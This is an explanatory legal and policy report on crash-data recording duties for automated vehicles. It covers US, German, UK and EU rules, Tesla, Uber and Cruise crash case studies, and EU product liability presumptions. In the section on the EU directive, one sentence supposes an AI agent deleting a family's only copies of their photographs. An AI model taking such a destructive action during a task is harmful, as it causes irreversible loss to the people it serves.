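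Arizona has required the least. Its 2018 governor's order and 2021 statute rely mainly on a company's written statement that its driverless vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails. The company must also give the state a plan for interacting with police. Neither the order nor the statute requires a recorder for the driving system. However, the 2018 order lets police give the company an ordinary traffic citation, which police in California cannot do. Arizona therefore has a clearer penalty for an illegal turn than California does, but less assurance that anyone will have a record of it.

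In practice, the records companies keep may differ less between states than the laws do. A company that runs the same model in Phoenix and San Francisco will probably use the same recorder in both, and an injured person in either city can seek the data through discovery. The injured person would be worst off if the vehicle was run by a small operator that had never planned to enter California and had no other reason to keep its logs.

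### Federal crash reports and recorders

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies to report automated-vehicle crashes since 2021. A crash counts if the ADS was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, according to a California Senate summary. The order would therefore cover a crash like Pony.ai's, which California's recording duty seems to miss.

In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, and companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash after learning of it. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. The shuttle's crash would qualify because the shuttle struck a cyclist. Less serious crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month.

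California's rules require companies to send the DMV the full federal report, and the June 2025 requirements will still apply in the state if NHTSA rescinds the order. The report may omit detection times, as in the Miami Beach case, but the DMV can use it to decide for which crashes to request the underlying data.

The federal rule on event data recorders (EDRs) would help the cyclist even less. It sets requirements only for EDRs that manufacturers choose to install in cars and other light vehicles. The recorder must save data if the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar device deploys. If a three-tonne shuttle moving at 3 metres a second strikes a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kilograms together, the impact changes the shuttle's speed by only about 0.3 km/h.

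In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash recording by event data recorders (EDRs) from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two measurements a second to ten. Compliance is due to start in September 2027. The change would help greatly after a motorway collision, but it makes no difference to the cyclist because the trigger for recording stays the same. Under a 2015 federal law, EDR data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve them.

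Congress has considered replacing the states' differing requirements with a single national regime. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version. A new bill with the same name came before a House subcommittee in early 2026. Under a national law, the cyclist could probably still sue, since Congress has long preserved most injury claims when it sets vehicle standards. But if the law removed California's recording duty and relied on the existing federal rules, the guaranteed evidence could shrink from 30 seconds of sensor data to a short report written by the company.

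## Three crashes in which the records mattered

In three American crashes, the company involved had recorded far more than the law required. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber gave federal investigators comprehensive data. Cruise had video of its robotaxi dragging a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, but left the dragging out of its first accounts. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the most important file, although the file was on its servers. The Uber and Cruise vehicles were driving themselves, while the Tesla had only driver assistance and was being driven by a human.

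### Tempe, 2018: the last 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and step in if something went wrong.

The table follows the reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents.

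| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Kept going |
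| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow a traffic lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

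Uber had also built in a one-second delay when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, during which the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

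The earlier mistakes probably mattered more than the delay, though the delay is the most shocking entry in the table. Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds, when the system first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42.

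Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements, and in 17 of them the braking system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

### What a perception-and-action record would have missed

The record that Chen and Hynd recommended to the UK government, which covers just perception and action, would have shown only part of this. It would include the changing classifications and the lack of hard braking, which might be enough for a damages claim. But predicting where an object will go is part of planning, so the record would omit the third column of the table, and with it the fact that the software repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as stationary. The one-second delay would look like slow processing, although Uber chose it deliberately, and a court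 might judge a deliberate choice more harshly than a malfunction.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, the car had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. From the speed data alone, an expert could mistake this for a late reaction to Herzberg. If a recorder saved just the planned path and the prediction for the person the car hit, an expert could avoid both mistakes. Even a full planning log would not include Uber's reason for the delay, which investigators had to learn from the company.

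The dash-camera video was a poor substitute for the vehicle's records. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested. Someone who had only the video might have concluded that no driver could have avoided her.

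The NTSB could check some of Uber's data independently. Volvo's factory-fitted electronics had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the crash, which matched Uber's figures for the car's motion. Investigators had no comparable second source for what the software perceived or planned, so they relied on the dataset and a playback that Uber supplied.

The records also counted against the operator, because a camera facing into the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, towards the place where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before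 impact.

Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks, so their case never tested this evidence in a civil trial. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the family had gone to trial, federal law would have barred them from using the NTSB's report in their damages claim, so they would have needed Uber's data and probably Uber's help in understanding it. Britain has yet to decide whether its own inspectors' reports can be used in such claims.

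### San Francisco, 2023: a video nobody explained

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran into her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) beneath the car.

Pulling over after a collision is an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre, so a bare list of events could make this crash look well handled. The video showed what had happened, but a log under the EU's current rules might list a detected collision, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and a vehicle "safely stopped", with no sign that a woman was underneath.

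Fortune reported that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. On 3 October its staff briefed officials from several agencies. Cruise later said that the staff "played, or attempted to play" a 45-second video that included the car pulling over. IoT World Today reported that internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff did not point out that the car had dragged the woman.

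California's DMV gave a harsher account, which the software engineer Luu summarises. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and had not disclosed that the car moved again. It said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars in the state.

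Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found no proof that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead regulators in the briefings, and blamed a fixation on correcting reports that the robotaxi, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* adds that the company did not correct its press statement even after learning the facts.

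Law professor Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about their dealings with each other. Smith also noted that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. NHTSA therefore received the information in writing, but weeks late.

In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty against Cruise, which had offered to settle (Cruise, 2024). In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of earlier crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission concerned a written report, so it doesn't strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the spoken briefings, but it makes a bad internet connection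 a less plausible explanation for the whole episode.

Those penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing the right to operate was probably much more expensive. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and that Cruise laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, the following month.

A duty to send the regulator a complete copy of the video and a written description of every movement until the vehicle's final stop would have helped the DMV. More recording would not have, since the video already existed. When a video is played during a call, what the regulator learns depends on the connection and on what viewers happen to notice.

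### Key Largo, 2019: the missing snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot was a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so McGee remained the driver and had to watch the road. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

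The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists facts that neither side materially disputed. Before the collision, the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. It gave no audible warning of them and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot gave a visual alert when it shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, but the car gave no cause for the shutdown. The sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

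Tesla's cars bundle the data from a crash into a file that the company calls a snapshot. According to Electrek, the snapshot from this crash combined sensor video, messages from the car's internal network and crash-recorder data. Tesla can turn such a file into an annotated video of what the car detected and planned to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file right after the crash, received confirmation that Tesla had it, and marked its own copy for deletion.

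About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. He told the jury that a technician had described the data as corrupted. The police kept the computers.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. Tesla searched its servers, found forward-facing video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the police. A joint inspection that October gave Tesla some more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot from the Autopilot computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it after the crash.

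According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a hacker known online as greentheonly found the data. He had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla had proposed switching the computer on to see what was on it, but he objected because starting it could trigger updates that overwrote the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes, at a Starbucks near Miami airport.

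The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the file and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in their favour or at least to declare the car defective. In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She found Tesla negligent in failing to locate the file, but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld data or tried to destroy it. She ordered the company to repay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs. That penalty seems proportionate because the plaintiffs had the data and the trial was still three months away, but it would have been far too small if the police had thrown the computer away.

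A retention period can also easily run out before an injured person sues. Angulo filed a federal claim against Tesla in August 2022, almost 40 months after the crash. The 39-month retention period proposed for Britain would have ended in July. Tesla already had reason to preserve the evidence because the Benavides family had sued in 2021. If Angulo had been the only person hurt, a company following the 39-month rule could have deleted the file a few weeks before he sued.

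### What the recovered data changed

Both sides claimed the snapshot helped them. The plaintiffs used it to make an annotated video, in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Its planned path runs straight through where the couple were standing. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been looking.

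At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds, so a warning at that distance would have given McGee very little time to look up and brake. But the plaintiffs also said the log data would prove that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, a distance the car would cover in nearly four seconds at that speed. The case for a warning is much stronger at that distance. Whether the system should have braked by itself is less clear, and even the plaintiffs' reconstruction expert, Alan Moore, had not firmly concluded that it should.

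In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the Benavides parents' suffering at $59 million (Hanson Bridgett, 2025), and Tesla owed about a third of that, $19.5 million, on the family's claim. Tesla's share of Angulo's compensation was $23.1 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone.

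It is hard to tell how much the fight over the snapshot contributed to that sum. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that the jury punished Tesla for a cover-up. Tesla had reason to stress this because it wanted the verdict thrown out, but jurors who heard about a missing file for three weeks probably did take it into account.

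Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. On 9 July, with the appeal still pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to overturn the award or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). Three times the $42.6 million compensation is about $128 million, so with that cut Tesla would still owe roughly $170 million in total.

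### Not recorded, not disclosed, not readable

Evidence can fail in three ways after a crash, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the data was never recorded. In Tempe, the Volvo module that logs the car's own safety systems had no data on how they behaved because they were turned off. Uber's test system recorded almost everything because its engineers wanted the data for development, but a commercial service in Arizona had no legal duty to do the same. A court order can't recover data that was never stored, so only a rule made before the crash can help, and it has to specify which data to keep.

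In other cases the data exist, but the company doesn't hand them over. The remedy is a deadline for supplying a full copy, with a penalty for missing it. But outsiders often can't tell missing data from undisclosed data. For more than a year, the plaintiffs in Florida were told that the car had never sent a snapshot, and they had no way to check. As a simple safeguard, a vehicle could send its owner a short receipt whenever it saves or uploads a crash file, giving the time, the file's size and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. The Tesla had received a confirmation of this kind from the company's servers, but the plaintiffs learned of it only by examining the car's computer.

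Data can also be useless to the person who receives them. The plaintiffs complained that Tesla had produced some of its logs in an "unsearchable and unusable format", and a court ordered the company to interpret the crash data as well as download them. The NTSB avoided this problem in Tempe because Uber supplied a playback and explained its software. An injured person can't count on such cooperation, or on finding an experienced hacker to extract the data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

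Publishing the file format would help, but an expert may also need the manufacturer's viewing software. In a case like the Tempe crash, the expert may need an explanation of what the driving software's internal states mean as well. Manufacturers will object that this exposes trade secrets. Courts already handle that objection by restricting who may see confidential material, and they could let an independent expert use the viewing software under the same restrictions.

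## EU product liability: what happens when evidence is missing

When Tesla failed to find the Key Largo crash file on its servers, an American judge ordered it to repay some of the plaintiffs' costs. An EU court applying *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) could go further and presume that the car was defective. The directive replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The presumption applies to companies that withhold evidence, so a company is better off if its recorder has already overwritten the evidence.

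### Software and its makers

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, this includes AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

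A manufacturer is anyone who makes a product, has someone else make it, sells it under their own brand or develops it for their own use. A robotaxi company that builds its own driving system is therefore a manufacturer even if it never sells a car, and it holds the logs. With the shuttle, one company may have built the vehicle, another may have supplied the driving software and a third may run the service. If the software was defective, the cyclist could claim the full amount from either the builder or the software supplier. If those companies are outside the EU, the cyclist could claim from the importer instead.

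Member states may not cap this liability, although German law caps the vehicle holder's liability. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A family might therefore have a claim if an AI agent deleted their only copies of their photographs, but would not if it booked the wrong flight.

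### Defects that arrive after the sale

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software it still controls. If the shuttle drove well when new, but an update two months later made it slower to brake for unidentified objects, the manufacturer would be liable for the update.

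The same applies if the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. It should not be liable if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to record when it offered each update and which vehicles installed it. An improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. If it did, a company might hesitate to fix its software after a crash.

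EU product liability law also covers products that keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Because the software may have changed since a crash, an expert who wants to rerun the crash may need a saved copy of the software as it was that day.

### Which products and which countries

The new rules originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December, closing a one-day gap between the old rules and the new. A shuttle first sold on 8 December stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030, unless it is modified so substantially that it counts as a new product. Two identical shuttles in one fleet could therefore fall under different laws, and the new rules on evidence would apply only to the one sold later.

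Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will probably miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

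These delays matter because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until Austria passes its law, a cyclist injured in Vienna cannot rely directly on the new disclosure rules against a manufacturer. After the deadline, however, Austrian courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Getting the evidence

Suppose the cyclist sues the shuttle's manufacturer in Germany. Article 9 of the directive requires the cyclist to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. According to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a coherent claim with some concrete support will usually be enough. The cyclist could use a medical report and the data that the holder must hand over under section 1g. That data might show that the shuttle was driving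 itself and hardly slowed down.

The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Section 1g does not cover perception and planning data, so this order is the cyclist's best route to that data. The cyclist could ask for evidence of when the software detected and classified the moving object, how the same version performed in tests with crossing cyclists, and whether other shuttles had braked late. A demand for all the source code would probably be disproportionate.

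A disclosure order can require the manufacturer to compile a new document from data it already has. The court can also require evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost is reasonable. The plaintiffs in Florida who complained about unsearchable logs could have asked a European court for logs in such a form. These powers are a large change in countries where courts traditionally order little disclosure. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than the country's existing rules.

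A manufacturer cannot refuse to disclose data just because they contain trade secrets. Under the German bill, a court can classify information as confidential if it might be a trade secret. The people involved in the case may not then use or reveal that information outside the case, even after it ends, and the court can penalise them if they do. The court can also limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing, but at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers must have access.

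Either side can ask the court to order the other to disclose evidence. If the company argues that the cyclist rode out too fast, for example, it can request data from the cyclist's phone or bicycle computer.

Article 9 applies only once the claimant has sued, so the cyclist must risk the costs of a lawsuit before seeing the manufacturer's data. It also covers only the two sides in the case. If the log exists only inside the shuttle, it belongs to the company that runs the service, and the manufacturer may have nothing to disclose. In Germany, section 1g fills part of this gap, but other countries may have no equivalent.

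Insurers may use these rules more often than injured people do. The holder's insurer will usually pay the cyclist first. If the insurer takes over the cyclist's claim, it can sue the manufacturer and has the same rights to evidence as the cyclist.

### What the court may presume

Article 10 lists five situations in which a court presumes a defect, causation or both, so the cyclist does not have to prove them.

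| What the cyclist shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The manufacturer has the detection data but ignores the court's order |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | A bicycle computer and a witness show the cyclist crossing at 14 km/h in plain view, when EU rules require the shuttle to avoid a collision |
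| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect | Hard to argue for late braking, but easier if the shuttle had driven into a parked van |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of the defect | Causation | Late braking typically leads to collisions |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain why the software waited, but the delay points to a defect |

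The last of these matters most for AI. According to the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or prove that its complexity makes the case difficult. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might set an even lower threshold, which may conflict with the directive because member states generally cannot adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

The manufacturer can rebut every presumption, but if it withheld the detection data, it would need other convincing evidence that the shuttle was safe, such as test results.

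Presuming a defect because evidence is missing also leaves open which defect the product had. To presume causation as well, the court must find that the injury is typical of "the defect in question", and a manufacturer could argue that an unspecified defect has no typical injury. The court should therefore presume the defect that the claimant alleged, in this case braking too late. Otherwise, a company could win by withholding the evidence needed to identify the defect.

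### The overwritten log

Suppose the shuttle went on sale in February 2027 and hit the cyclist on 1 June. Its recorder overwrites that day's entries after 78 days, on 18 August. The cyclist sees a lawyer on 1 September, sues the manufacturer in December and obtains a disclosure order in March 2028. The manufacturer replies that the entries no longer exist.

If the shuttle uploaded a copy that is still on the manufacturer's servers, the reply is wrong and the court should presume a defect. It should make no difference whether employees hid the file or just searched badly, because the presumption, unlike the penalty in Florida, does not depend on motive.

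If there is no copy, this presumption probably does not apply, because the manufacturer has to disclose only what is at its disposal. The German bill is even clearer, since it applies the presumption only if the defendant has disobeyed a court order. The manufacturer has not broken a recording rule either, because the EU's technical rules let the recorder overwrite its oldest entries.

The cyclist could still argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. The directive gives technical or scientific complexity as the main reason, but not the only one. The cyclist would have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with a bystander's video or the manufacturer's test results for the same software version. A court may also find the shuttle defective if someone has already proved a defect in another vehicle from the same production series.

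The result is more troubling if the manufacturer deletes its copy after learning of the injury. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer writes to the manufacturer on 1 August 2027 and an employee wipes the file the next day. If the rule is read literally, a company would benefit from deleting the evidence before the court can order its disclosure. A court could avoid this result by relying on the presumption's purpose, which is to encourage disclosure.

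National law may also help the claimant, because the directive lets member states set other penalties for failing to disclose evidence. If a party deliberately destroys a document, German courts can accept the opponent's account of what it contained, and they have extended this approach to some documents lost through carelessness. A court would have less reason to penalise the manufacturer if the company running the shuttle had failed to keep the only copy.

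A lawyer who acted before 18 August could have asked a German court to secure the log before any lawsuit because it might soon be lost. The directive leaves such national procedures in place but does not require them. It also does not require the manufacturer to save the log after learning of the crash.

### Evidence that never existed

A shuttle without a recorder is treated differently from one whose recorder has overwritten its data. According to the recitals, a product that lacks the legally required means of logging breaks a mandatory safety rule, so the court should presume that it is defective. The recitals need to explain this because a log does not prevent collisions, and a manufacturer could otherwise argue that the recording rule was not meant to protect cyclists from injury. A manufacturer might still try that argument, because recitals guide courts but do not bind them as the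 articles do.

This presumption applies only to logging that another law requires. Current EU rules do not require the shuttle to record when it detected the cyclist, so the lack of that record would not count against the manufacturer. If the EU adopts the new UN requirements on sensor data and camera images, a vehicle without the equipment to record them could be presumed defective. A technical committee that adds an item to the list of data a vehicle must record may therefore also make it easier to sue manufacturers whose vehicles don't record it.

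### Does it pay to keep records?

A manufacturer deciding whether to store detection data that no law requires has to guess how courts would rule without the data. Suppose it expects 100 claims like the cyclist's, and the data would prove a defect in 50 and show that the software was not defective in the other 50. With the data, the manufacturer would lose 50 cases. That is 20 more than it would lose if courts without the data found for the claimant in 30 cases, but 20 fewer than if they did so in 70.

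The incentive therefore depends largely on how readily judges accept that a defect is likely. Nobody knows this yet, but companies will be able to learn it from the final judgments that member states must publish from their appeal courts. Until then, a cautious manufacturer might well record less, especially if it doubts its own software.

Manufacturers also have reasons to record more. They may need evidence that the cyclist was partly at fault, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. (Finland does not allow the second defence.) Engineers also need the data to improve the software, but they may need it for only a few weeks. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. They must normally sue within ten years of the product going on sale, or within 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

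The directive thus gives manufacturers a strong reason to install the recorders that other laws require and to hand over the data they have. Its effect on voluntary records is uncertain, and it does little to stop routine deletion. A duty to preserve data about a known injury would fix most of these problems, as it would in Britain.

### The AI Liability Directive

Alongside the directive on products, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It dealt with fault liability, so it could have helped people harmed by careless users of AI as well as careless developers. It could also have covered discrimination and financial loss where national law allowed compensation for them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes its two main tools as a power for courts to demand evidence and a presumption of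 causation.

Suppose an AI screening tool rejects a job applicant and she suspects discrimination. Under these rules, she would first have asked the tool's developer or the employer for evidence about the system. If they refused and she could show that her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered them to preserve and disclose the evidence, even before she sued for damages. If they disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

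The presumption of causation was linked to the EU's AI Act, which regulates high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. If a rejected job applicant proved that the developer had breached the Act by training its tool on poor data, and the breach had probably influenced her rejection, the court would have presumed that it had. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss. The developer could have rebutted the presumption, or avoided it by showing that she could reasonably obtain enough evidence herself.

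For developers of high-risk systems, the proposal limited the presumption of causation to listed breaches, which concerned training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and failures to correct known problems. The list did not include the AI Act's logging duty, so missing logs alone would not have triggered the presumption. The court's power to order the preservation of evidence would have been more useful for preventing records from being overwritten, although somebody would still have had to ask the court in time.

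The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance's earlier criticism of European AI regulation at a summit in Paris may have influenced the decision, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* also points to the technology industry's push for simpler rules. Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, was interested in continuing work on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

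The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive left the EU with 27 national systems of fault liability and no common minimum for AI cases. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would itself have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the proposal let member states keep rules more favourable to claimants, but the rules are hardly less fragmented without it.

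Another objection is that the directive would have added another layer of law when the AI Act was new and the revised product liability rules already covered software. This is persuasive for the cyclist, who can use those product rules, but much weaker for the job applicant, because product liability does not cover discrimination. Supporters wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, and the applicant would still struggle to get the evidence.

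The European Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal in October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission said it would consider either a revised proposal or a different approach. That July, a study by law professor Andrea Bertolini for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had recommended a different approach, favouring strict liability for high-risk AI systems. Under strict liability, claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness from a company's internal records, but they would still need evidence that the AI system had caused the harm.

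## How far liability explains the recording duties

The table compares the rules for a vehicle with no driver on board, such as the shuttle. "Proposed" marks a duty that no law yet imposes.

| | Germany | UK | California | EU and UN approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who compensates first | The holder, usually through its insurer | The insurer, if the vehicle is on the government's list | Nobody automatically; the victim must prove a claim | Not covered |
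| Who must record | The holder, using equipment the manufacturer supplies | The authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) or operator (proposed) | The manufacturer, which must fit a recorder | The manufacturer, which must fit a recorder |
| What triggers storage | A supervisor's intervention, an accident or near-accident, an unplanned swerve, a disturbance | Switching on or off, a detected collision (proposed) | Any collision in autonomous mode | EU: 17 listed occurrences. UN, from about January 2027: also time-series data around events such as collisions |
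| How long the data must last | No minimum for the holder | 39 months (proposed) | Three years after the collision | No set period |
| Who may demand the data | Supervising authorities and people with a claim | The regulator; insurers (proposed) | The DMV, and the parties to a lawsuit | Left to EU and national law |
| Penalty for failure | No fine in the ordinance for failing to store | A fine or suspension, once ministers make the rules | Restriction or loss of the permit | No approval to sell the vehicle |

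Liability law only partly explains these duties. If it explained them fully, whoever pays for a crash would have to keep the record, and only Germany clearly requires that. People most often dispute who or what was in control, which explains the records of cars with a human driver but not those of driverless vehicles. The time an injured person has to sue explains most of the retention periods that lawmakers have chosen for crash data, though several sets of rules contain no period.

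### Who pays and who records

Germany's section 1g fits the theory well, because the holder pays the cyclist and also stores the data. But parliament may also have chosen the holder to make supervision easier. The same Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), obliges the holder to send the data to the supervising agency, the federal motor transport authority (KBA). Vehicles have registered holders, so the KBA knows whom to ask. Liability explains the 2017 rule for cars with a driver less well. The holder was strictly liable for those cars too, but parliament left the choice of who must store the data to a later ordinance.

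In Britain, the insurer pays first, but the ASDE or the operator would have the log. The insurer NFU Mutual complained about this when the Law Commissions consulted on their reforms. It warned that court deadlines could force an insurer to decide whether to accept liability before seeing any data, according to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses.

If the insurer recovers its money from the ASDE, then the ASDE, which holds the log, bears the final cost. This could support the theory that liability explains the recording duties. But that liability is also a reason not to leave the log with the ASDE. New Law Journal reported concern that companies would hesitate to release data if they expected an insurer to sue them.

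California requires the manufacturer to fit the recorder and to prove that it can pay for damage its vehicles cause. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), this proof is required in addition to the owner's insurance and does not determine who is liable.

A simpler explanation accounts for everything in the table except the German holder's duty. Lawmakers place the recording duty on the company that needs the regulator's permission, whether that is type approval in the EU, a permit in California or an authorisation in Britain. The regulator can then refuse permission if there is no recorder.

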